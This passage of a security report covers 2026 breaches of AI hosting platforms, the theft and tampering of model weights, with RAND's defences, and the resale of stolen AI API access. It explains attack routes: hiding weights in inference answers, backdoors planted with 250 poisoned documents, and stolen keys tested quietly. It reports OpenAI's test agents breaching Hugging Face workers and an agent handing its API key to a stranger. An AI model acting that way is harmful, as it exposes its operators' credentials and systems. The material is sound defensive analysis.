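The weaknesses Railway could have fixed beforehand were Temporal's trust in the build credential and the misconfigured identity binding. Railway could not have planned to fix the build host's flaw, which was unknown, and it could not have removed the permission to decrypt, because customers' programs needed their keys to start.

Removing either would have broken the intruder's path. Temporal's trust is the better one to remove, because every later step depended on the source code that the intruder found there. The credential had already failed elsewhere, and if Temporal had refused it too, the intruder would have been left with a credential for uploading container images and whatever else was readable on the build hosts. The intruder could still have done harm, particularly to customers whose builds ran on the same hosts, but could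 not have reached the variables of 100,000 workspaces by the recorded route.

Fixing only the identity binding would have left the intruder with Railway's source code and most of a day to search it for another mistake, and large codebases usually contain more than one.

Railway could apparently have stopped Temporal from trusting the build credential without disrupting any builds, since no build was meant to use the credential there. Dunagan and colleagues searched Microsoft's graph for arrows of this kind. Such arrows are hard to notice. A list of the permissions Railway intended the build credential to have would not have included Temporal, so a reviewer would have had to try the credential on each internal system, as the intruder did.

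### Two incidents at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI had two incidents in October, which press reports sometimes confuse. It detected the first on 6 October. Infobae, citing the company's bulletin, reports that someone used internal credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. An evaluation job puts test questions to a model and scores the answers. Developers often use a second model to score the answers, and if that model belongs to another provider, the job needs that provider's API key.

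The second incident began on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Inc. Russia reports that attackers used access gained there to enter Fireworks' development systems the next day. They started an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks noticed suspicious activity the same day. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* relays Bloomberg's report that the attackers accessed tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

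The sources disagree about whether the attackers reached model weights and, if so, in which incident. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats*, which draws on TechCrunch, lists the stolen data but does not mention weights.

| | First incident | Second incident |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Detected 6 October | 23–24 October |
| Way in | Internal credentials | A cloud provider that hosted development machines |
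| Data reached | Infobae: environment variables, with no evidence of access to models, training data or queries. UNN: payment information, datasets and partly built models | Inc. Russia: payment information without card numbers, details of customers' resources, datasets and model weights. UA.News: payment information, some datasets and Notion chats |

Inc. Russia attributes its list to a statement that Fireworks made on 9 November. If the magazine reports the statement correctly, Fireworks has acknowledged that weights were among the compromised data. UNN's version could also be right if investigators later found more in the first incident than the early bulletin described. Attackers therefore probably reached some weights in at least one of the incidents, but it is unclear from these accounts which one.

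The harm also depends on whose weights they were. Fireworks mostly runs open models, which anyone can already download. The loss would be serious for a customer who had trained a private version of one on its own data. UNN's "partially created" models sound more like these private versions, but none of the accounts identifies an affected model or its owner.

iTnews reports that Fireworks has linked a breach of its systems to a criminal group that deals in stolen model access. The company believes the attackers wanted money and may have meant to sell the access they obtained.

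### Notion, Uber and Cursor

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks' servers to run open models that answered some of its users, and to sort users' questions by type for Insights, a feature that gives companies statistics on how their staff use AI. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that Fireworks told Notion about the intrusion on the evening of 2 November, nine days after noticing suspicious activity, and that Notion's developers at first thought the attackers had reached only synthetic test data.

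Notion cut its connection the next morning anyway and deleted its files from Fireworks' systems. This proved sensible when Fireworks warned on 6 November that real customer records might be involved and confirmed the list two days later. But the attackers still had what they had copied in October.

The attackers got transcripts of chats with Notion's AI from less than 1% of workspaces. Most of the transcripts did not contain the author's name or the workspace's ID, but they did contain whatever users had typed, including any passwords or API keys. Notion told affected users to replace any exposed credentials. The same UA.News article describes the cause as misuse of internal credentials, which fits the first incident, but the dates and TechCrunch's account both suggest it was the second.

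Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers that the thieves took their personal data, including names, addresses, dates of birth and driving licence numbers. Uber confirmed that the theft was connected to Fireworks, which had access to some of its data. A driver trying to find out which companies held her licence number would have been unlikely to learn about Fireworks, and even less likely to learn about Fireworks' cloud provider.

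At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, the attacker did more than read data. The attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had given Fireworks. This exposed information that included other credentials, which the attacker used to publish a malicious extension, according to Inc. Russia's report on Cursor's statement of 13 November. Cursor notified customers on 30 October, three days before Fireworks told Notion. Cursor found and blocked the attacker's last activity on 1 November.

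A malicious extension can steal credentials from the machines of developers who install it, as the GitHub breach in May showed. The Cursor attack therefore linked a supplier's cloud account to the laptops of people who may never have heard of the supplier. Cursor's access graph would need an arrow from Fireworks to Cursor's publishing credentials, but Cursor could have drawn it only if it knew what the key it gave Fireworks could reach.

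### Credentials on Hugging Face's dataset workers

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. Its dataset workers are machines that process the datasets users upload. Like Railway's build hosts, they handle material from strangers and need credentials for other systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing ran code on 41 of these workers. The agents gained access to private repositories and credentials, and reached connected infrastructure, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

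Code running on a worker can read any secrets in the worker's environment variables. A fixed database password is especially useful to an intruder because it can keep working after the code on the worker has stopped.

The records of such an attack contain the credentials the attackers used, so sending those records to a commercial model would have given another company a copy of Hugging Face's secrets. During the investigation, Hugging Face analysed the records on its own infrastructure with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. This kept the attack data and the credentials in it within the company's environment, according to a passage quoted from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

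### Wiz's count

On 30 October, Wiz, a security company owned by Google, listed nine AI developer platforms that had disclosed incidents that month, from Fireworks on 6 October to Northflank on 30 October. Infobae reports that Wiz then added Brev (owned by Nvidia), Trigger.dev, Chainstack, kernel.sh and Blacksmith, bringing the total to 14. The list had grown to 15 by the time iTnews wrote about Railway's report. Wiz also noted social media posts about an unconfirmed attack on another platform, RunPod.

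There were fifteen break-ins at similar companies within about five weeks. Wiz found no vulnerability common to them and too little evidence to attribute them all to the same attackers. In the publicly described cases, the intruders mostly went for environment variables, above all keys to AI models.

Wiz's explanation is that resellers have made such keys easy to turn into money, which attracts more thieves. It traced two keys stolen from one of the platforms to heavy use of Amazon's AI service, which supports this explanation. Attackers could also have used stolen credentials to move from one platform to the next, because these companies are often each other's customers. The key that Cursor gave Fireworks worked this way, but Wiz has not shown that attackers moved between platforms across the whole list.

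The total may also miss some breaches. Northflank told customers to assume that all their environment variables were compromised after it received an alert from Wiz, but other platforms may have had intruders and received no such alert. The list also gives equal weight to incidents of very different sizes. OpenCode, a coding tool, put its losses at more than 1% of its customers, while Zeabur, another hosting platform, announced that it would close because of its breach.

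### Limiting what one intruder can decrypt

A platform can't give up the ability to decrypt, but it can limit how much any one machine decrypts. Suppose a deployment machine normally handles 200 workspaces an hour and the platform caps it at 1,000. An intruder who controlled that machine for 26 hours could get the variables of at most 26,000 workspaces, about a quarter of Railway's maximum, and reaching the cap could trigger an alarm within the first hour. The intruder would start with the most promising customers, so the loss would probably fall by less than three quarters. After an outage, when the platform has to restart everything at once, someone would have to lift the cap, and an intruder who understood the system could wait until then.

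The platform can also divide its customers into groups and give each group its own encryption key and deployment machines. If Railway split its 5.4 million workspaces into 1,000 groups, a credential that could decrypt only one group's secrets would expose about 5,400 workspaces. This limits the exposure only if no shared system can access every group. A deployment pipeline normally can, and the intruder at Railway came in through that company's pipeline.

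Workload identity federation would remove many of the stored keys. The platform would issue signed tokens that customers' programs exchange for short-lived credentials, so its database would hold no keys for providers that accept these tokens. An intruder who controlled the platform's signing system could still impersonate customers' programs, but only until they lost that control and the last credentials expired.

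Customers would have to set up federation with each provider, and many services still accept only a fixed key or password. So a program that uses federation to access a model may still depend on a database password stored on the platform.

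## From a stolen credential to model weights and training runs

The keys and passwords that the intruder took from Railway were short strings of text, but model weights can fill terabytes, so a valid login at an AI developer may not be enough to copy them. An intruder also needs permission to read the weights, a way to decrypt them, and a connection that can carry them out before anyone notices.

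### Reading and decrypting

A thief copying encrypted weights from storage needs permission to use the decryption key as well as to read the files. Someone who controls an inference server doesn't need the key, because the server has usually decrypted the weights already and loaded them into the memory of its GPUs, the chips that run the model.

In the invented company, different credentials would take an intruder different distances:

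| What the intruder has | Can read the weights? | Can decrypt them? | Still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's API key | No, only the model's answers | No | Another way in |
| A storage administrator's login | Yes | No | Permission to use the key, and a way out |
| The training credential | Yes | Yes | A way out |
| Control of an inference server | Yes, in memory | The server has already done it | A way out |
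| A token for writing to the model registry | Perhaps not | No | Nothing more, if the aim is to replace the model |

Someone can copy a model's weights without opening the file that stores them. RAND points out that even a function that returns a single weight can reveal the whole model if someone runs it enough times. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives users the full weights. RAND suggests that researchers use a few reviewed functions that let them run and fine-tune a model without opening the file.

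Emergency access can bypass these protections. Experts told RAND that even at organisations with several layers of protection, some employees in operations or legal departments have "break glass" access, which can include every relevant encryption key. Some of these departments have little technical knowledge, so their staff may be easier to deceive than engineers.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND's 2024 report describes nine categories of attack vectors, 38 in total, which are techniques that bring someone closer to stealing weights. Four categories cover ordinary digital intrusion: running unauthorised code, using existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical break-ins, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence (such as bribery and extortion).

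The four vectors in the credentials category are tricking an employee, guessing or cracking a password, finding an exposed credential, and using one foothold to collect more credentials. Any of these might give an attacker direct access to the weights, but they can also support other kinds of attack. For example, an attacker with an employee's login could reset the counters that limit a customer's API requests, then collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model without accessing the weights.

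RAND found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of these vectors against real systems. Its feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts mostly agreed about digital intrusion but differed widely about spying and physical attacks. RAND also warns that strong security in one category does not make up for weak security in another. If a researcher leaves a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, an intruder can ignore the defences around the first.

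### How long the copying takes

A model with 1 trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and a little over nine days at 10 megabits per second.

Limiting outbound traffic gives defenders more time to notice a theft. If the limit stretches a theft from two hours to nine days, the thief has to stay unnoticed for more than a week. The limit also works when nobody knows how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network.

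Anthropic announced such limits on 22 May 2025, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). Anthropic called them "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", egress being traffic leaving a system. They were among more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights. Anthropic said these measures were meant to protect the weights against non-state attackers.

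To protect against leading state-sponsored groups, RAND suggests limiting a protected site's total outgoing traffic to about 5% of the size of the weights per year. Hardware should enforce the limit, for instance through cables with limited bandwidth, so that an intruder with an administrator's password can't raise it. For the 1-terabyte model, the limit would be 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second, so copying the full file would take 20 years.

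Such a limit would also restrict legitimate use. If each customer receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, then 50 gigabytes a year is enough for only about 4,600 customers. A developer could serve 460,000 by running 100 protected sites, each with its own limit, but an intruder who got into all of them and took a different part of the model from each could copy the whole model in about ten weeks. RAND's experts disagreed about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they would be both ineffective and very disruptive.

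Compressing the answers would ease this conflict. Text compresses very well, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes using this to set stricter limits. In the most extreme version, a weaker model outside the protected site writes the reply to the customer after asking the most capable model a limited number of questions. The most capable model answers them without sending out any text.

### Compression and slow channels

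*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that thieves can compress a model further than developers do, because developers need it to run quickly, while a thief can accept a copy that takes a lot of computation to repair. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter and repaired it with further training. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by only 1.6%.

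The table applies that rate, and the more common 4 bits, to the trillion-parameter model.

| Bits per parameter | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 5% of the original size per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 20 years |
| 4 | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 10 years |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 19 minutes | 32 hours | 2.9 years |

If the developer has a 10% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, a thief who needs 9.3 days succeeds about 38% of the time, and one who needs 32 hours succeeds about 87% of the time. The 10% is invented, but Brown and colleagues use the same calculation. The last row may not be realistic, because they tested the full process only on small models, though they found signs that larger models compress better. RAND had already advised developers in 2024 to set limits as if the weights were at most a tenth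 of their actual size.

A thief can also divide the file among many slow connections. A hundred connections at 100 kilobits per second carry as much as one at 10 megabits, and none looks unusual on its own. Limiting each account or connection therefore does little to stop the theft. RAND's proposal is to count the total across all of them.

Restricting where traffic may go, as OpenAI does on its research cluster, also does little if the thief controls one of the permitted destinations. An inference server has to send data to customers, and some of them may be fake accounts that receive pieces of the model hidden in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) examines this case, assuming the attacker controls the inference server completely. The defender benefits because weights are large and a language model's output is predictable enough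 to check, but customers make so many requests that even a little hidden data in each answer adds up. The paper explicitly excludes a thief who uploads the weights through a developer's laptop, so checking answers is useful only once the developer has closed that route.

### Why research ideas are harder to confine

None of this protects what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. A hundred-page document takes up about 300 kilobytes as plain text. An attacker could copy it out in about three minutes under the same limit that would make copying the full weights take 20 years.

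RAND's separate study of this problem, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), draws on consultations with 20 experts and lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most come from the earlier report. Six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, coaxing information out of an employee in conversation, and learning it from a former employee.

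A developer can restrict weights to a few servers but can't do the same with a training method, which exists in code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who works on it. The experts said that even the attention mechanism, on which today's language models depend, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They also judged that the weakest attackers they considered, such as an amateur with a few days and $1,000, could use exposed credentials.

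The New York Times reported in 2024 that an intruder had got into an internal OpenAI forum early the previous year and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, but insights about the technology accumulate in forums like this one. Insiders can take such information more easily than outside intruders. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. He had pasted material from company files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

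Stolen weights are useful immediately. A stolen method is worth little without the computers and staff to train a model, but a thief who has them can use the method in every later model. To show what is at stake, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing research into parts and giving each employee access only to the parts their work requires. An intruder with one researcher's login can then access only one project. This makes research harder, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. An internal coding assistant can defeat compartmentalisation if it can read the whole codebase and answers questions from people who can't.

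### Two-person approval

A developer can require two people to approve access to model weights. In the earlier example, an intruder had about a 10% chance per year of compromising at least one of the 20 machines that could reach the weights. If any two of the machines' owners must approve access, the intruder has to compromise two machines, and the chance falls to about 0.4% per year.

Requiring two people to approve a change adds less protection than it would if their accounts could only be compromised separately. One tampered editor extension can infect both machines, and the attacker who poisoned LiteLLM in October had both of the accounts needed to approve a release. RAND recommends a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that controls access to weights, so that an intruder with several accounts can't propose and approve a change overnight. It also warns that the procedure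 can be bypassed through routes such as a "force submit" button or direct access to the files.

Two-person approval leaves a larger gap for automated jobs than for human users. Nobody approves each request when a training job reads its checkpoint, so an intruder who takes over the job's identity can read it under an approval that two people gave weeks earlier.

### Protected GPU memory

Confidential computing is designed to protect weights from whoever controls the server. The processor and GPU set up a closed area that other software, including the operating system and the cloud provider's administration tools, can't read. The hardware then produces a signed statement of which program is running there. A separate key service checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the developer has approved the program. On Nvidia's H100, the first GPU to offer confidential computing,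 data is encrypted on its way to the GPU. Hardware barriers rather than encryption protect the memory inside the chip's package, although people often describe the memory as encrypted.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this as a next step, though in mid-2024 RAND thought the GPU versions might not be ready for production use. RAND wants the approved program to be able to use the weights only to run the model and return its answer. An intruder with the server's administrator password could then stop the model but not copy it.

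An attacker may still be able to extract the weights from the closed area by exploiting a flaw in the approved program. Someone who can change the list of approved programs can add their own. Training is harder to protect than inference because researchers change the code every day, and approving a program offers little protection if nobody has time to review it.

RAND noted in 2024 that the GPU versions also did not protect against physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered keys that such systems use to sign statements that a machine is protected. An attacker with these keys could make a key service accept an unprotected machine as a protected one, including a machine with Nvidia GPUs. The attacker has to be able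 to open the server, so this matters most when the developer doesn't trust the people who run the data centre.

### Changing a model instead of copying it

An intruder with write access can tamper with a model despite limits on outbound traffic, because tampering requires sending almost no data out.

An attacker may need to change very little training data to plant a backdoor in a model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly varied with model size. Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, and it is unclear whether more harmful behaviour would be as easy to plant. Someone with a stolen credential for the dataset storage could add 250 documents in seconds, and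 people reading through the dataset would be unlikely to find them.

Changes to training code can affect every later run, though colleagues may notice them in review. Using write access to the registry to replace the weights takes effect fastest, because the inference servers load the new weights the next time they start. Some model file formats can also contain code that runs on loading, so a tampered file may give the intruder control of the servers. Developers can counter tampering by signing the weights at the end of training and having servers refuse any file whose signature doesn't match. Signing doesn't help if the intruder controls the training job, because the job would then give the tampered model a valid signature, much as LiteLLM's release process signed a poisoned package.

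#### Hugging Face tokens in 2023

In late 2023 the security company Lasso Security searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face access tokens. It found 1,681 that worked, belonging to users at 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. Of these tokens, 655 had write permission. Some would have let Lasso change the repositories from which other companies download the weights of widely used models such as Meta's Llama 2. Lasso did not report that anyone had made such changes.

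The affected companies revoked their tokens. Hugging Face blocked a type of organisation token that it had already declared obsolete but that could still read data. In 2024, after a separate intrusion, it removed organisation tokens altogether and improved its detection of leaked tokens. It also introduced tokens that users can restrict to particular repositories. These changes reduce the damage from a leaked token, but people still leak tokens. In November 2025 the security company Wiz reported that one prominent AI company had exposed a Hugging Face token with access to about 1,000 private models.

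An attacker could replace some Hugging Face models without stealing a token. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when an author deleted an account, someone else could register the name and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that fetched the model by name would then load the replacement. Unit 42 used this method to run its own code on Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms, and Google began checking daily for abandoned names.

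#### A training job on Vertex AI in 2024

In 2024, Unit 42 found a different problem in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. A customer's employee can give Vertex AI a program to run as a training job. The job runs under a service account that Google creates for the purpose, and this account had far broader permissions than the employee. It could read and write all the project's cloud storage and read its database tables. Someone allowed only to start a training job could therefore gain access to nearly all the project's data by putting a few commands in the job.

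The researchers also uploaded and deployed a malicious model, which let them reach other models in the same project and copy adapters, small files that hold the changes made by fine-tuning. When a company has fine-tuned an open model on its own data, the adapter may be the only part worth stealing. A 100-megabyte adapter takes 80 seconds to transfer at 10 megabits per second, so a transfer limit designed for terabytes would not stop its theft.

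Google fixed both problems before Unit 42 published them in November 2024. In March 2026 Unit 42 reported a similar problem in a newer part of Vertex AI, where the default service account for hosted AI agents could read all the storage in a customer's project. Google revised its documentation and advised customers to use their own service account with narrower permissions.

### Weights on other people's hardware

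A developer that ships a model to phones or to a customer's servers gives up most of these controls. It can't limit outbound traffic from someone else's network or require two of its own employees to approve access. The security of the weights then depends on the device that holds them, and a phone's owner can study it for as long as they like.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021) examined 1,468 Android apps that ran machine-learning models on the phone and found that 41% did not protect the model at all. Simple methods could still extract the model in 66% of the cases where the app encrypted it, because an app has to decrypt a model before running it. Newer phones have better hardware protection, but developers generally respond to the risk by shipping only models whose theft they can tolerate.

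### The leaks that are public

According to RAND, one of the most capable models of its time has leaked irreversibly in one certain case (Meta's LLaMA) and one arguable case (a model from Mistral). Neither leak is known to have involved a break-in.

Meta released LLaMA's weights in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a file-sharing link anyone could use. Any of the many recipients outside Meta could have shared a copy.

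In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies it, but didn't say whether Mistral had used it to trace the leak. Brown and colleagues recommend watermarks, which help a developer find out where a stolen copy came from, because they are cheap and fairly hard to remove.

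An earlier leak did begin with an intrusion. NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and images, announced in October 2022 that someone had broken into its GitHub account and other repositories. Its source code and image models soon appeared online. The models were only a few gigabytes each, so limits on outbound traffic would have had little time to work. The Fireworks intrusion may be another case, if reports that it exposed model weights are right.

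The record of known leaks probably reflects which leaks become public more than which ones happen. The public learned of the LLaMA, Mistral and NovelAI leaks because someone posted the files for anyone to download. A government that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

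## Stolen access to inference APIs

A thief with a customer's API key can use a model without copying its weights. The security company Sysdig named this practice LLMjacking in May 2024. On 2 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published a report on the cases they had seen that year. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

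### From a stolen key to a paying customer

Some thieves search public code for keys that developers have published by mistake. For *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Entro Security leaked Amazon cloud keys on purpose and recorded who tried them. The first attempts came after 17 minutes on average. Help Net Security reports that the intruders in Google's and Mandiant's cases more often started with a cloud credential, such as a service account key, a GitHub token or a session token. Cloud companies sell access to language models alongside storage and servers, so a credential created for storage may also give access to a model.

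A group that Google calls UNC6993 broke into one victim's cloud through a misconfigured service account key. It also ran a fake sign-up portal for an AI user group and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an active access token. The token let the attackers bypass the visitors' passwords and MFA.

The thief next has to test the key without alerting its owner. According to Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients, factures à un million*, some thieves send a request that limits the model's answer to a single token, which costs too little to trigger an alert for unusual spending.

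Wiz tracked two keys stolen from one of the developer platforms attacked in October. Infobae reports that someone tested each key within 30 minutes of the theft, sending one request from a home internet address that was being used to try several organisations' keys at once. One of the keys was then used for between 14 and 120 calls a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. Heavy traffic began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours to Bedrock, Amazon's service for using language models, and stopped when the company fixed the problem.

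The other key had restrictions on its use. After seven days it appeared in what looked like a reseller's pool, and one address made about 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours. The same version of the same program had examined both keys beforehand. Each owner therefore had several days to revoke the key before the large charges began, but very little unusual traffic to warn them.

A working key may give access only to a weak model or allow only a few requests a minute, so thieves try to expand that access. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's finding that UNC6993 tried to create more API keys and enable AI services in victims' cloud projects, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruder turned on AI services that the victim had left off, so even a company that doesn't use AI can get a large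 AI bill.

Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a May 2026 case that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The intruder had a long-term access key for a cloud account that was not allowed to use AI models. After a first attempt was refused, the intruder obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions and used the provider's administration console to complete the requirements for model access. The intruder then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before rate limits slowed the traffic.

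In one of Google's cases, another intruder kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around such limits, and checked the victim's billing page to see how much the traffic cost. Intruders can also request higher limits. @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes an intruder who entered a company's Google cloud with an exposed GitHub token and applied for a larger quota of graphics processors. The intruder ran several large machines at the company's expense.

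To sell access, a reseller runs a model gateway much like the one a company sets up for its own staff. Google calls these services "LLM Mixers". A buyer's program sends a request to the gateway, which replaces the buyer's key with a stolen one, forwards the request to the model provider and sends back the answer. The gateway also measures how much each buyer uses. The provider sees a valid key and the gateway's address, but not the buyer.

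The requests in CrowdStrike's case looked like they came from many customers working on unrelated things. They varied in length and went to several models in several regions, with small requests in between to check that the service was still available. In one of Google's cases, an attacker registered a web address that resembled one of the victim's internal machines and used it to pass the victim's access to a resale service called newapi.pro. Someone reading the victim's network logs might have mistaken the traffic for the company's own.

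When a victim revokes a key, the gateway can switch to another. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says some sellers guarantee a free replacement if a provider blocks the buyer's account. These sellers need spare credentials, which may be why one of Wiz's keys received only a few calls a day for several days. Resellers can still run out of working keys. Jet Night, a reseller, announced several outages on its Telegram channel, and Google thinks victims probably caused them by revoking their keys.

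### From role play to resale

Malware News' *LLMjacking*, a copy of Sysdig's first report, describes a proxy that attackers could have used to resell stolen access. In May 2024, Sysdig did not yet have proof that they were reselling it or intended to.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), published four months later, examined what the intruders used the models for. About 95% of the content was role play, mostly sexual, which is expensive because the conversations are long. Sysdig now listed resale among the attackers' motives. The buyers were people whom AI services had banned or who were in countries under sanctions. One user was apparently a student at a Russian university who used a stolen Amazon credential for a final-year project about a chatbot, when sanctions limited Russians' access to American services.

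Sysdig could read these conversations only because the intruders had left the victim's detailed logging on. More careful intruders checked for logging first and either avoided accounts that had it or turned it off. The 95% figure is therefore based on careless intruders, and professional criminals may have used the models quite differently.

Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that by January 2026, silver.inc, the resale site behind Operation Bizarre Bazaar, was offering access at discounts of 40–60%. Discounts on underground markets reached 97% in September. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told journalists that his team had seen only a few incidents at the start of the year and now saw a real ecosystem. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* also reports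 that, according to Collier, personal AI accounts sell for little on criminal forums, while company accounts are worth more.

Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. Google puts a comparable legitimate subscription at $100 to $250 and concludes that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. The price alone would not prove this, since a reseller could also share one legitimate subscription among many buyers. But Google also found an attacker who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys and made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need a month's fees from more than 16,000 subscribers to cover that bill.

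The thieves earn much less than their victims lose. If a reseller sold $1 million worth of usage at a 97% discount, it would take in $30,000. The reseller pays nothing for the tokens, and a buyer with an unlimited plan pays nothing extra for long requests, so neither has a reason to limit usage.

Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking, in which they use a victim's computers to produce cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking uses up a victim's resources gradually, while LLMjacking can run up a large bill within hours. The report doesn't show how common such bills are. Companies are more likely to call in Mandiant after a large loss, so Mandiant's cases probably overrepresent expensive thefts.

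### Why a stolen call costs 4 cents or $2

The average cost of a call was about fifty times higher in Google's Jet Night case than in Wiz's two cases.

| Case | Calls | Time | Estimated cost | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys supplied to Jet Night (Google) | More than 500,000 | Under 8 hours | Nearly $1 million | About $2 |
| Two traced keys (Wiz) | About 2.5 million, of which at least 1.7 million succeeded | 43 hours in total | Over $100,000 | About 4 cents, or 6 cents per successful call |
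| Cloud account in May 2026 (CrowdStrike) | Nearly 200,000 | 2 minutes | Not published | Unknown |

Model providers charge by the token, and usually charge more for tokens written by the model than for tokens it reads. If a model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a request with 3,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000 costs 4 cents. A call in which a coding agent sends 300,000 tokens of code and earlier conversation and gets back 20,000 costs $2. Agents often resend the conversation at every step, so a long task can consist of many expensive calls. These prices and lengths are invented, but they show that an ordinary difference in use can produce the whole gap. A difference in the models could also account for part of it.

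The estimates also measure different things. Wiz used list prices, but large customers often negotiate discounts, and many providers charge less for text that a program has sent before. Sysdig's original estimate of $46,000 a day was the hypothetical cost of using a Claude 2 model around the clock at the account's limits. In September 2024 it raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for the newer Claude 3 Opus. Google's similar figure two years later is for charges that intruders actually ran up.

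The cost in CrowdStrike's case is hard to estimate from the number of requests. 200,000 requests would cost $8,000 at 4 cents each, or $400,000 at $2 each. Many may also have failed when the rate limit took effect.

A bill for stolen API use can hurt a small company more than a larger bill would hurt a large one. A development firm in Mexico that normally spent $180 a month on Google's AI services was billed about $82,000 for two days in February 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026).

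Some attackers may run up a victim's AI charges to cause financial damage, which CrowdStrike calls "cost harvesting". On a usage chart, this could look the same as resale of stolen access.

### Three weeks at METR

METR lost a key in March 2026, two months before the campaign against its logins. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal server in Amazon's cloud and controlled them through a web page. An AI had written most of the page's code. The page was meant to require a Google login, but a flaw disabled the login without warning, and anyone on the internet could use the page for several days.

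METR suspects that the attacker found the page by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to language models. The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent gave it. The attacker also added an SSH key to the server to keep access. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not lose that money.

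METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its tests use huge numbers of tokens and often produce strange error messages, many of them false alarms, so heavy use and rate-limit errors seemed normal. Its internal dashboard showed rate-limited requests to some people but not to everyone. Finally, METR was not paying for the usage, so its budget did not cap it, and at the time METR had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

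Like METR, many AI developers and research groups run large experiments at irregular times, often with free or discounted credits, so a sudden increase in API use may only mean that a colleague has started a new test. METR discovered the theft when it realised that the increase did not come from any evaluation. To spot a theft this way quickly, a company has to know which experiments are running and which key each one uses. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and now monitors keys for unusual use.

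The researcher had no access to sensitive data, so the stolen key worked only with public models. METR classifies keys as more sensitive if they give access to unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, or a model's hidden reasoning (the text it writes before its answer, which developers often don't show customers).

### OpenCode and the question of distillation

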